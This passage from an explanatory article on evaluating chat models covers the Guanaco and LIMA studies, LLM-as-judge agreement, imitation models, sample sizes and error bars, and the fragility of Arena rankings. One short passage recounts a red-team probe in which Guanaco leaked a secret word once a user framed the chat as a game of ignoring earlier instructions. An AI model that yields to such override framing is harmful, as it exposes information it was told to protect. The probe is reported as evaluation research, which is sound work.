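The researchers used MMLU as a fixed-answer benchmark, with five solved examples in each prompt. The table shows how LLaMA-65B scored after training on three of the datasets. The last column is the score GPT-4 gave the model, as a percentage of the score it gave ChatGPT.

| Training data | MMLU | 80 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | not reported |
| FLAN v2 | 63.9 | 48.4% |
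| Alpaca | 62.5 | 70.7% |
| Open Assistant (Guanaco) | 62.2 | 99.3% |

The model trained on FLAN v2, a collection of 1,836 language tasks rewritten as instructions, has the best MMLU score in the table but less than half of ChatGPT's score on the prompts. Guanaco has the lowest MMLU score, below even the model with no extra training. Anyone choosing between the two by MMLU would pick the one that GPT-4 scored far lower at chat.

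The contrast is sharper for smaller models. Guanaco-7B scored 36.6 on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25, but reached 87.0% on the prompts. It trailed the large FLAN v2 model by 27 points on MMLU and led it by 39 points on the prompts.

Dettmers and colleagues suggest that a model does well on whichever test most resembles its training data. FLAN v2 resembles MMLU much more than it resembles a chat, so training on it helps only with MMLU. Their results for 13-billion-weight models, each trained on one of eight datasets, support this. The rank correlation between MMLU and chat scores works out at only 0.14 across all eight datasets, but rises to 0.71 without FLAN v2. (Rank correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.) The rankings of the other seven datasets were therefore broadly similar, and most of the mismatch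 came from FLAN v2, which was built from benchmark-like tasks.

Although the paper shows that MMLU predicts chat quality poorly, the researchers used MMLU questions to choose their training settings. For most of the datasets, they also trained only on the answers and not the instructions, which raised MMLU scores by about one point. They did not check how this affected chat quality. They probably relied on MMLU because it is cheap to run and gives a clear number.

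### GPT-4 against the crowd workers

GPT-4 and the crowd workers each judged a tournament on the 80 prompts. The ratings in the two columns are comparable because both tournaments had the same eight systems and an average rating of about 1,000.

| System | Rating from people | Rank | Rating from GPT-4 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1 | 1348 | 1 |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 | 2 | 1022 | 2 |
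| Guanaco-7B | 1010 | 3 | 879 | 8 |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 | 4 | 992 | 3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 | 5 | 974 | 4 |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 | 6 | 913 | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 7 | 966 | 5 |
| Bard | 909 | 8 | 902 | 7 |

The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.55 between the two rankings and calls the agreement moderate, but the ranks it prints give about 0.62. With only eight systems, one model can change the correlation substantially, and leaving out Guanaco-7B raises it from about 0.62 to 0.96.

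Crowd workers ranked Guanaco-7B third, and GPT-4 ranked it last. The workers' ratings imply that it would beat ChatGPT in 63% of comparisons, while GPT-4's imply 38%. There is no answer key, but GPT-4's ranking seems more plausible. All four Guanaco models were fine-tuned on the same conversations, so the larger ones should be better, and GPT-4 ranked them strictly by size. Their MMLU scores follow the same order, at 62.2, 57.0, 46.4 and 36.6 from largest to smallest. The crowd workers placed the 7B model above the 13B model and level with the 33B model. With only 80 prompts, this could be chance, or the workers may have rewarded something a small model does as well as a large one, such as writing fluent, orderly answers.

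Agreement was much weaker on single comparisons. The paper measures it with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and reports 0.42 among the crowd workers and 0.25 between GPT-4 and the workers' majority vote. If the three possible verdicts were equally likely by chance, these values would correspond to raw agreement of about 61% and 50%.

The MT-Bench figures with ties counted imply a kappa of about 0.45 between two people and 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person. People agreed with each other about equally well in the two studies, but GPT-4 agreed with them much less on the Vicuna prompts. More closely matched models can't fully explain this gap, because they should have lowered agreement among people too. Dettmers and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 and the workers had partly different preferences. GPT-4's preferences may also be closer to those of MT-Bench's graduate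 students than to those of crowd workers.

As with MT-Bench, judges can agree weakly on single answers and still rank the systems similarly. Once the researchers averaged GPT-4's judgments over both orders, it always preferred system A to C if it preferred A to B and B to C. This consistency is evidence that its judgments are reliable, but not that they are valid.

People ranked GPT-4 first by a wide margin, but GPT-4 rated itself 172 points higher than they did. Against an opponent rated 1,000, that is the difference between winning 88% of comparisons and winning 73%. The authors list this among the judge's possible biases. Self-preference is an obvious explanation, but if GPT-4's answers were more accurate in ways crowd workers didn't notice, an unbiased expert would also have rated it higher than they did.

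GPT-4's ranking also depended on the choice of prompts. The researchers had it judge answers to a second set of prompts, 953 user messages from Open Assistant data held back from training. ChatGPT rose from fifth place to second, ahead of every Guanaco model, even though these prompts came from the same source as Guanaco's training data. No crowd workers judged this larger set, so it isn't known whether human rankings would have changed too.

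Others can recheck most of these comparisons because the project's code repository, UW NLP's *QLoRA*, includes the models' answers and the ratings from GPT-4 and the crowd workers.

### Searching for failures by hand

The authors also read Guanaco-65B's answers to both sets of prompts and looked for patterns, because they doubted that summary scores show whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. When they noticed a pattern, they wrote a prompt to bring it out where it would be wrong. If the model seemed long-winded, for example, they told it to answer yes or no without explanation. They called the prompts that made the model fail "lemons" and those that didn't "cherries", and published some of each.

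Guanaco correctly answered that the capital of Zambia is Lusaka. When asked for the birth year of the singer who popularised "I'll Keep the Lovelight Burning", it named the wrong singer, Al Jolson, though it gave his birth year correctly as 1886. Both answers had the same tone.

Some refusals seemed arbitrary. Guanaco declined to reverse the words in a short sentence and offered to explain the sentence's grammar instead. It was also bad at refusing when it should. When told to keep the word "banana" secret, it withheld the word from a user who asked directly, but revealed it as soon as the user described the conversation as a game whose goal was to ignore earlier instructions.

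Other attempts to break the model failed. It rejected the premise of a question about how scientists had confirmed that the earth is flat, and it explained that it couldn't know the current time. Guanaco had mixed results when reasoning about what other people know. It reasoned correctly about a story in which someone moves a pen while its owner is out of the room, but in a similar story about beans, it assumed that a character knew about a move he hadn't seen.

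The authors considered mathematics Guanaco's biggest weakness. Asked to factorise 1,833, Guanaco called it a prime number and then gave the factors as 2 × 3² × 17, which multiply to 306. The authors wrote that the model was "wrong twice" and gave the factorisation as 3 × 17 × 43. That is also wrong, because the product is 2,193. The correct factorisation is 3 × 13 × 47.

A second slip is in the example meant to show that Guanaco tends to be accurate when it shows its work. The problem asks how much Lee earned by mowing 16 lawns at $33 each, plus three tips of $10. Guanaco first gives the answer as $582, then correctly calculates $558. The authors don't mention the contradiction. These small errors show that hand review depends on how carefully people check, even when they are experts looking for mistakes.

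This kind of search has other limits. The authors acknowledge that they did not try to cover everything Guanaco might do and could only hope that the answers they sampled were representative. The search can prove that a failure exists, but it can't show how often users would meet one, because the researchers wrote the prompts to cause failures. The published examples also don't include ChatGPT's answers, so readers can't tell which of these faults ChatGPT would have avoided.

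When the authors compared Guanaco-65B with ChatGPT on the 80 prompts, they disagreed with one another about many of the answers. They give no figures, but they attribute the disagreement to subjective preference. This fits the crowd workers' results, where agreement fell further when both systems were strong. In such cases there may be no single correct verdict for a judge to match, and the reported winner depends partly on the preferences of whoever did the judging.

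### Crowd workers and imitation models

If crowd workers did overrate Guanaco-7B, a second study from the same month suggests how that could happen. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers. Several groups had used this cheap technique to build chatbots that seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT.

The same researchers had been optimistic about it shortly before. In April, *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) presented a 13-billion-weight LLaMA trained largely on conversations with ChatGPT and other public dialogue data. About 100 crowd workers compared its answers with ChatGPT's on 180 real user queries and rated Koala's at least as good in more than half of cases. The researchers suggested that small models could capture much of the performance of large ones, but warned that they might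 pick up the large models' confident style before their accuracy.

For the follow-up, Gudibande and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations users had shared online. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of this data. Around 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The researchers removed prompts about code because they didn't think crowd workers could judge the answers reliably.

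The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This measure counts ties in the imitation model's favour, so its score rises when a worker can't tell two answers apart. Even so, the researchers write that the quality of the models surprised them at first.

They then ran the models on fixed-answer benchmarks: MMLU, a set of programming problems called HumanEval, and Natural Questions, which asks for short facts. General imitation training did not improve scores on these benchmarks and sometimes lowered them. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions.

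| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers in the benchmark's style | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The last row shows that the benchmark could detect an improvement. Training on a small dataset for this one task closed more than half of the 13-billion-parameter model's gap to ChatGPT, while training on a far larger general dataset made its score worse.

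The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT wrote a list, plain LLaMA also wrote one 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT also contained a list in 83% of cases. GPT-4 described 57% of plain LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone, against 98% of the imitation model's. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct and the imitation model's is entirely wrong.

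Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expertise or much time miss factual errors in confident, well-organised answers. The evidence is strong but partly indirect, because the accuracy figures come from benchmark questions and not from the 255 answers that the workers read. The workers also recognised a real improvement that a test of short facts doesn't measure. The imitation models stayed on task, while plain LLaMA often ignored what the user had asked for.

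Some of the decline on Natural Questions may also be due to format. Answers must exactly match the reference, so a model that has learned to reply in full paragraphs could lose points for correct facts. The researchers attribute the declines to a tension between conversational training and the benchmarks. Format is a less convincing explanation for the lack of progress on MMLU, where the model only has to choose a letter.

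The published version of the study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), is a little more positive about imitation. It adds a test of news summaries, scored by word overlap with a reference summary. General imitation training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.1 to 28.7 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 27.3 to 30.7, while ChatGPT scored 39.9. The researchers now accept that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic answers, but they still find that more imitation doesn't close the gap in ability.

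A GPT-4 judge would not have exposed the problem. Its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', rising with model size and changing little as the amount of imitation data grew, though they favored ChatGPT somewhat more. GPT-4's low rating of Guanaco-7B therefore doesn't prove that style doesn't generally mislead it.

People wrote Guanaco's training conversations, so it was not an imitation model. But a model can learn the style of good human answers as easily as it can learn ChatGPT's style, and Guanaco's reply about Al Jolson is likewise confident and mistaken.

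### Comparison with Arena votes

In June 2023, a month after the Guanaco paper, LMSYS published Arena ratings that included Guanaco-33B. These ratings provide an outside check because Guanaco's developers chose neither the prompts nor the voters. The table converts each set of Elo ratings into the share of comparisons that Guanaco-33B should win against ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

| Judge | Prompts | Guanaco-33B's expected win rate |
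|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 80 Vicuna prompts | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 80 Vicuna prompts | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 953 Open Assistant prompts | 48% |
| Arena voters | Their own | 41% |

Arena voters are no more expert than crowd workers and can also be swayed by style, so their figure can't be treated as the correct one. It does suggest that Guanaco's near-parity with ChatGPT depended heavily on the 80 prompts. GPT-4's scores on MT-Bench also suggest this. It gave Guanaco-65B 6.41 out of 10 and GPT-3.5 7.94, so Guanaco got 81% of GPT-3.5's score, compared with 99.3% on the Vicuna prompts. GPT-4 was the judge both times, so the difference comes from the questions and from scoring each answer separately instead of alongside another model's.

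MMLU does not measure chat ability, but ChatGPT scored clearly higher on it than Guanaco-65B, at 70.0 to about 62. Each method in the two studies revealed something that at least one of the others did not.

| Method | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-answer benchmarks | Imitation training added little knowledge or skill | FLAN v2 produced a poor chatbot |
| GPT-4 as judge | FLAN v2's poor chat answers; the likely weakness of Guanaco-7B | How little extra imitation data had taught the models |
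| Crowd workers | Imitation models had become better at following instructions | Factual errors in confident answers |
| The authors' reading | Specific faults, such as invented facts and a leaked secret | How common the faults were, and two errors in their own examples |

Gudibande and colleagues recommend using raters who know the subject and prompts hard enough to distinguish good models from ones that only sound good. Both cost more than crowd workers and ready-made questions, so it is tempting to use few prompts.

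## How many prompts or votes a comparison needs

MT-Bench and the main Guanaco comparison each used 80 prompts. Another 80 of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores, and an evaluator can use the first set alone to estimate how much the scores would differ. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) showed how to do this for language models, with formulas that researchers in other sciences already used to plan experiments. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool, so the test score is an estimate of the score on the whole pool.

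### The standard error of a win rate

Score each prompt 1 if the model wins and 0 if it loses, and let p be the model's true win rate, the share it would win over the whole pool. The variance of a single result is its average squared distance from p. A win lies 1 − p away and happens with probability p, while a loss lies p away and happens with probability 1 − p, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of what remains:

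standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a win rate is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. With 80 prompts and two evenly matched models, it is √(0.25 / 80) = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true win rate, so the 95% interval is about plus or minus 11 points. A model that wins 44 of 80 comparisons, or 55%, could have a true win rate anywhere from 44% to 66%.

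The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. The 500 prompts of Arena-Hard give a margin of about 4.4 points, and the 953 Open Assistant prompts for which GPT-4 judged answers in the Guanaco study give 3.2. Counting ties as half a win reduces the margin a little but also moves the win rate towards 50%, which makes a difference between the models harder to detect. None of these margins include systematic errors, such as a judge's preference for long answers.

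### Planning for a difference of a given size

Before running a comparison, an evaluator needs to know how many prompts would reveal a difference worth caring about. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Detecting it here means that the measured win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true win rate has to be a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Setting the lead equal to the sum of these two distances and solving for n gives:

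n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The table applies this to several win rates, along with the rating gap each one corresponds to on Arena's scale.

| True win rate | Rating gap | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | about 50 |
| 60% | 70 | about 200 |
| 55% | 35 | about 780 |
| 52% | 14 | about 4,900 |

Eighty prompts are enough to detect a large difference, such as that between GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, but they would detect a true win rate of 60% only about 40% of the time. A model needs at least 49 wins out of 80, or 61%, to pass the significance test, so a model with a true win rate of 55% can pass only if its measured lead is more than twice its real lead. These figures assume a single comparison planned in advance, not the best result from several versions.

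An unreliable judge further increases the number of prompts needed. If a judge agrees with people 70% of the time and its errors are random, a 55% win rate shrinks to 52%, and the developer needs about 4,900 prompts instead of 780. Judge calls cost less than human readings, but at this level of agreement an evaluator needs more than six times as many.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

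Some prompts are hard for every model, so if two models answer different prompts, one may score higher just because its prompts were easier. In a paired analysis, both models answer the same prompts and the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt, which cancels much of the effect of prompt difficulty.

Suppose two models answer the same 200 prompts and a grader marks each answer pass or fail. Model A passes 136 (68%) and model B passes 120 (60%). An analysis that uses only these totals has to add the two models' variances. It gives A a lead of 8 points, plus or minus 9.4, so B could be the better model.

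Comparing the models prompt by prompt gives a more precise estimate without collecting new answers. Suppose both models passed 108 prompts and both failed 52. These 160 prompts don't favour either model. Of the other 40, A alone passed 28 and B alone passed 12. The standard error of the per-prompt differences is 3.1 points, so A's lead is 8 points, plus or minus 6.1, and chance is no longer a good explanation for it.

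In general, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two models tend to succeed on the same prompts. A pairwise comparison already has this advantage, because the judge sees both answers to one prompt. Paired analysis matters most for fixed-answer benchmarks and single-answer grading, where developers often publish only each model's total.

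Miller gives an invented example comparing two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions and trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164. The paired 95% interval for the mathematics difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points in Galleon's favour. The HumanEval interval runs from 7.2 points in Dreadnought's favour to 1.0 in Galleon's, so it includes zero, and the evidence for a difference is weaker there even though the gap is larger.

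His estimate of how much pairing reduces variance contains an arithmetic error. For two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, he says the variance falls by one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his own formula gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, a reduction of one half. The error carries over into his example of planning a test, where he calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points with 80% power takes 969 questions, when the corrected figure is 727.

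Both figures assume that the evaluator can read each model's exact probability of answering correctly. If each model answers every question once and is marked right or wrong, the number of questions needed rises to about 3,600. Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions came from an overestimate, but 1,000 is still too few to detect a 3-point difference in most chat evaluations.

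### Related questions and repeated runs

MT-Bench's 160 answers per model come from only 80 two-turn questions. A model that misunderstands the first request often carries the mistake into the second, so the second score adds less information than a score on an unrelated question would.

The 160 answers count as 160 independent ones if the correlation between a question's two scores is 0, about 107 if it is 0.5, and 80 if it is 1. A simple and safe method is to average the two turns into one score per question and use n = 80. The same applies to the Guanaco study, where three crowd workers judged each comparison, so the 240 votes on a pair of models covered only 80 prompts.

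For larger groups of related questions, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for how much scores in the same group rise and fall together. He calculated them for results from Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. That made it about as precise as a test with 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times as large. The correction was only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test, so an evaluator has to calculate it for each test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the idea to planning, where earlier results can help an evaluator decide how many separate sources to draw problems from.

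Evaluators can also collect more scores by running the same prompts again. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and the other from randomness in the model's answers. Averaging K answers to each question divides only the second part by K. His example assumes that questions range evenly from those a model never gets right to those it always gets right. The table uses the same assumption to show how much different efforts would help.

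| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 5.6 points |
| 80 | 2 | 4.6 points |
| 160 | 1 | 4.0 points |
| 80 | 10 | 3.5 points |
| 800 | 1 | 1.8 points |

With 80 prompts, the standard error would never fall below 3.2 points, no matter how many answers the model gave to each. Adding prompts reduces both parts of the variance, so for the same total number of answers, it is better to use more prompts, unless good prompts are much harder to get than answers.

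Rerunning the judge on the same prompts and answers helps even less, because it averages out only the judge's own randomness. If the judge always gave the same verdicts, ten runs would return the same 80 results each time. An evaluator who counted these as 800 results would report a margin of error of 3.5 points instead of 11, despite having no new information.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. At temperature zero, a model will always get a true-or-false question right if it would otherwise do so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it would otherwise be right 40% of the time. This removes the randomness from the answers but moves the scores on different questions further apart. In one of his examples, it triples the minimum variance that resampling can reach. In another, it raises the same model's average score from 67% to 75%.

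### Very small samples

The plus-or-minus formula relies on the normal approximation, which treats the possible results as a bell curve around the true rate. This approximation works well for two evenly matched models compared on 80 prompts, but it fails badly when there are few prompts or when nearly every answer passes.

If a model passes ten safety prompts out of ten, the estimate of p is 1, so p(1 − p) and the standard error are both 0. The formula then gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though ten passes can't prove that the model never fails. With 78 passes out of 80, it gives 94% to 101%, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

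The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every possible true rate for which the measured result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of the measured one. If the true rate were 72%, the standard error with ten prompts would be about 14 points, and a perfect score would be just within range. The interval for ten out of ten is therefore 72% to 100%. For 78 out of 80, it is 91% to 99%.

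The 2023 chat model LIMA gave safe answers to 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. The Wilson interval for that result is 31% to 83%, so ten prompts are too few to tell whether LIMA would answer most such prompts safely.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true success rate, then counted how often each type of interval contained that rate. With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which an evaluator gets by repeatedly resampling the existing results, also contained it too rarely. If a model passes ten questions out of ten, for example, every resample contains only passes, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

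Wilson and Bayesian intervals both came close to their stated 95% coverage even in small samples. The Bayesian method starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates on the results. For ten successes in ten trials, it gives an interval of 71.5% to 99.8%, almost the same as Wilson's. It also extends more easily to paired and clustered results, where the researchers found that the standard methods again failed on small samples.

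Miller's work and that of Bowyer and colleagues mostly apply to different cases, although Bowyer and colleagues present theirs as a correction to Miller's. Miller's formulas need a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that the formulas work with thousands. They decline to set an exact cutoff. They argue that the better intervals they recommend take only a few lines of code and perform no worse on large samples, so an evaluator has little reason to check whether a sample is large enough for the older ones.

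### The top of Arena in November 2026

Arena has far more data than any prompt set, but it also has to distinguish between models that are much closer together. In its text ranking dated 22 November (Arena, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a score of 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. The ranking covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes.

A gap of 7 points gives Carbon an expected win rate of 51%. Detecting that with 80% power would take roughly 19,000 direct votes between the two models, even with no ties. Votes against other models also help, because the Bradley-Terry model can compare the two through shared opponents, but each of the two would need about 39,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, even if those opponents' ratings were known exactly.

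Carbon seems to have had about a tenth of that. In a more detailed Arena table, which lists makers but not model names, the top two Google models score 1526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes and 1522 ± 5 from 20,779. The scores suggest that these are Carbon and Argon. The margins appear to be 95% intervals, since the standard error formula gives almost the same values when converted to rating points. On these figures, Carbon leads by 4 points, plus or minus about 11. Arena lists a rank spread of 1 to 3 for both models, so it does not treat their order as settled.

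The gap also changed within a week. On 18 November, Arena (2026) rated the two models at 1,526 and 1,521, a difference of 5 points. In a version of the detailed table without ties, Arena rates the top two at 1,550 ± 13 and 1,547 ± 7. Changes of this size are expected when voters can barely tell two models apart.

Larger gaps on the same table are better supported. The top model leads fourth place by 19 points, with a combined margin of error of about 12. This lead is probably real, but it corresponds to winning only 53% of votes between the two. Someone choosing a model for everyday use could reasonably choose based on price or speed instead.

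### Removing a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change a ranking's leader. Trying every set of votes is impossible, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They then deleted the votes that contributed most and recalculated all the ratings. The recalculation confirms every change they reported, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader.

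| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.2%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.2%) |
| MT-Bench, LLM judge | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) |
| MT-Bench, human labellers | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

The Chatbot Arena data is an old public sample from the time of GPT-4, much smaller than the data behind the current ranking. Its top two models were versions of GPT-4, and the paper is inconsistent about which one led. In the two votes the paper prints, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to two small models, Vicuna-13B on a question about Python packages and StripedHyena-Nous-7B on ideas for C++ projects. Deleting those two losses could only have raised GPT-4-0125-preview, so it must have started second.

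Upsets like these strongly affect Bradley-Terry ratings. If the ratings predict that a model will win 90% of its votes against an opponent, a loss pulls its rating down nine times as hard as a win pushes it up. When Huang and colleagues showed the two pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it rated GPT-4's answer clearly better both times. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, suggests in MIT News' *Study* that the voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

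Deleting the two most damaging votes is a worst case. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, it stayed the same in all 100. Two votes could change the Chatbot Arena leader because the top two models were almost tied. Basketball rankings were nearly as fragile, which suggests that the cause is close competition rather than something peculiar to chatbots.

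Confidence intervals solve part of the problem. Arena also ranks models by whether their intervals overlap, so models it can't separate share a rank. Under that system, changing which models held first place required deleting 29 votes instead of 2. That is still only 0.05% of the votes. Huang and colleagues argue that intervals and deletion tests check different things. An interval estimates how much the result would vary with a new random sample of votes, while a deletion test checks whether a few unusual votes decided the result in the existing sample. Deletion tests also work when votes are not independent, for example because one person cast many of them.

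Huang and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's greater stability to its expert labellers and carefully written questions. The gaps between its models probably matter at least as much, because it compared only six and GPT-4 was well ahead. When the researchers removed every vote involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, the number of deletions needed to change the top-ranked model rose from 2 to 38. Removing the models in second to fifth place raised it to 63.

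They recommend that ranking sites ask voters how confident they are, check votes more carefully, and use prompts that better separate good models. The choice of prompts could matter most when comparing close rivals. If harder prompts raised a 55% win rate to 60%, a comparison would need about 200 votes instead of 780. But the ranking would then describe performance on hard prompts, which may not be what most visitors ask.

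## Choosing which checkpoint to report: LIMA and Llama 4

The sample sizes worked out so far assume a single comparison, planned in advance. Developers usually have many checkpoints to choose from, and a score used to pick the best one tends to overstate how good that checkpoint is. The 2023 LIMA paper dealt with this by choosing a checkpoint of its chat model on one set of prompts and testing it on another. Two years later, Meta advertised an Arena score from a different version of Llama 4 than the one it released.

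### Perplexity and answer quality

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how little chat training a strong base model needs. They trained LLaMA-65B on only 1,000 examples: 600 from the advice sites Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit, 50 language tasks, and 200 prompts that they wrote and answered themselves. They suspected that a model gains almost all its knowledge before chat training, which mainly teaches it what format to answer in.

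The training run went through the 1,000 examples 15 times, and each pass is an epoch. A model that sees the same answers so often may start to memorise them, so the developer has to decide when to stop. The usual signal is perplexity on held-out text, which is text the developer has kept out of training:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. If perplexity on held-out text starts to rise, developers normally conclude that the model is memorising its training examples, and they stop training or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

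Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out perplexity would have selected a worse version of LIMA. Perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose during training while the model's answers got better. The researchers first noticed this by reading the answers. They then had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the grades rose along with perplexity. They saw similar trends in models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters and with other mixtures of training data.

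Perplexity and response quality can diverge because perplexity depends on the probability the model gives each token of somebody else's answer, not on what the model would write itself. Suppose a held-out answer has ten tokens. Early in training, the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.5 and the tenth 0.1, for a perplexity of 2.3. Later it gives the nine a probability of 0.8 and the tenth only 0.0001, and perplexity rises to 3.1. The drop in the tenth token's probability outweighs the improvement in the other nine. That drop may do no harm in a conversation, where the model would use a different word that might be just as good.

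The ChatGPT grades are also an imperfect measure of quality. An answer earns a 6 under the grading instructions by using headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so some of the rise in grades may reflect better layout.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) found a similar result in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Layout can't explain it, because they used mathematics and commonsense questions with answers that a program could check. In each of 75 training runs, they picked the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Validation loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so picking the lowest perplexity would select the same checkpoints. These checkpoints scored 0.76 points lower on average than the last checkpoint of the same run, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 1.32 points.

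Perplexity still works well for predicting how larger base models will rank from the results of small ones. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) took existing small base models, each trained on one of 25 different collections of text, and checked whether their ranking matched that of larger models trained on the same collections. On a set of hard mathematics problems, counting correct answers put 51% of pairs in the right order, about the same as guessing. A relative of perplexity, calculated from the probability of the correct answer, put 90% in the right order. Small base models get nearly all such problems wrong, so counting correct answers hardly separates them. These models were also still learning to predict text in general, whereas LIMA was being trained repeatedly on the same 1,000 examples.

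### LIMA's development and test prompts

Zhou and colleagues had no automatic signal they trusted, so they chose by hand among the checkpoints from epochs 5 to 10, using answers to 50 development prompts. They had split into two groups that each wrote 250 prompts. They used 200 of Group A's prompts for training and the other 50 for development. They removed some problematic prompts from Group B's set, which left 230 for testing, and added 70 questions from Reddit to bring the test set to 300.

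Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model. With 300 prompts, the margin of error is about 5.6 points. These figures include ties, so the 58% against Bard doesn't mean that LIMA won most of those comparisons.

The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the same answers and measured how well the raters agreed on 50 shared comparisons. Two raters got one point for the same verdict, half a point if only one called a tie, and nothing if they picked opposite winners.

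| Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two crowd workers | 82% |
| A crowd worker and an author | 81% |
| Two authors | 78% |
| GPT-4 and a crowd worker | 78% |
| GPT-4 and an author | 79% |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was on a par with human raters. But the half points raise all these agreement figures. If the three verdicts were equally common, two raters answering at random would score 56%. Corrected for chance agreement, 82% becomes about 0.6 and 78% about 0.5, which is close to the MT-Bench results with ties counted. The margin of error on 50 comparisons is around 11 points, so the test could also have missed a sizeable gap between GPT-4 and people.

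A footnote in the LIMA paper reports "significant contact between the groups before the annotation process", which left traces in the data. The separate test set was still useful because nobody chose a checkpoint by its answers to Group B's prompts. But the contact could have made the test easier for LIMA than for its rivals if Group B asked the kinds of questions that Group A had answered for LIMA's training set.

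The researchers read LIMA's answers to 50 random test prompts. They rated half of the answers excellent and found that six (12%) failed to do what the prompt asked. For 43 of the 50 prompts, the training set held an example with a somewhat similar format. They then gathered 20 prompts with no such example, and four answers (20%) failed. The higher rate might mean that LIMA does worse on unfamiliar requests, but the samples are too small to tell.

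### How much the best of several scores overstates

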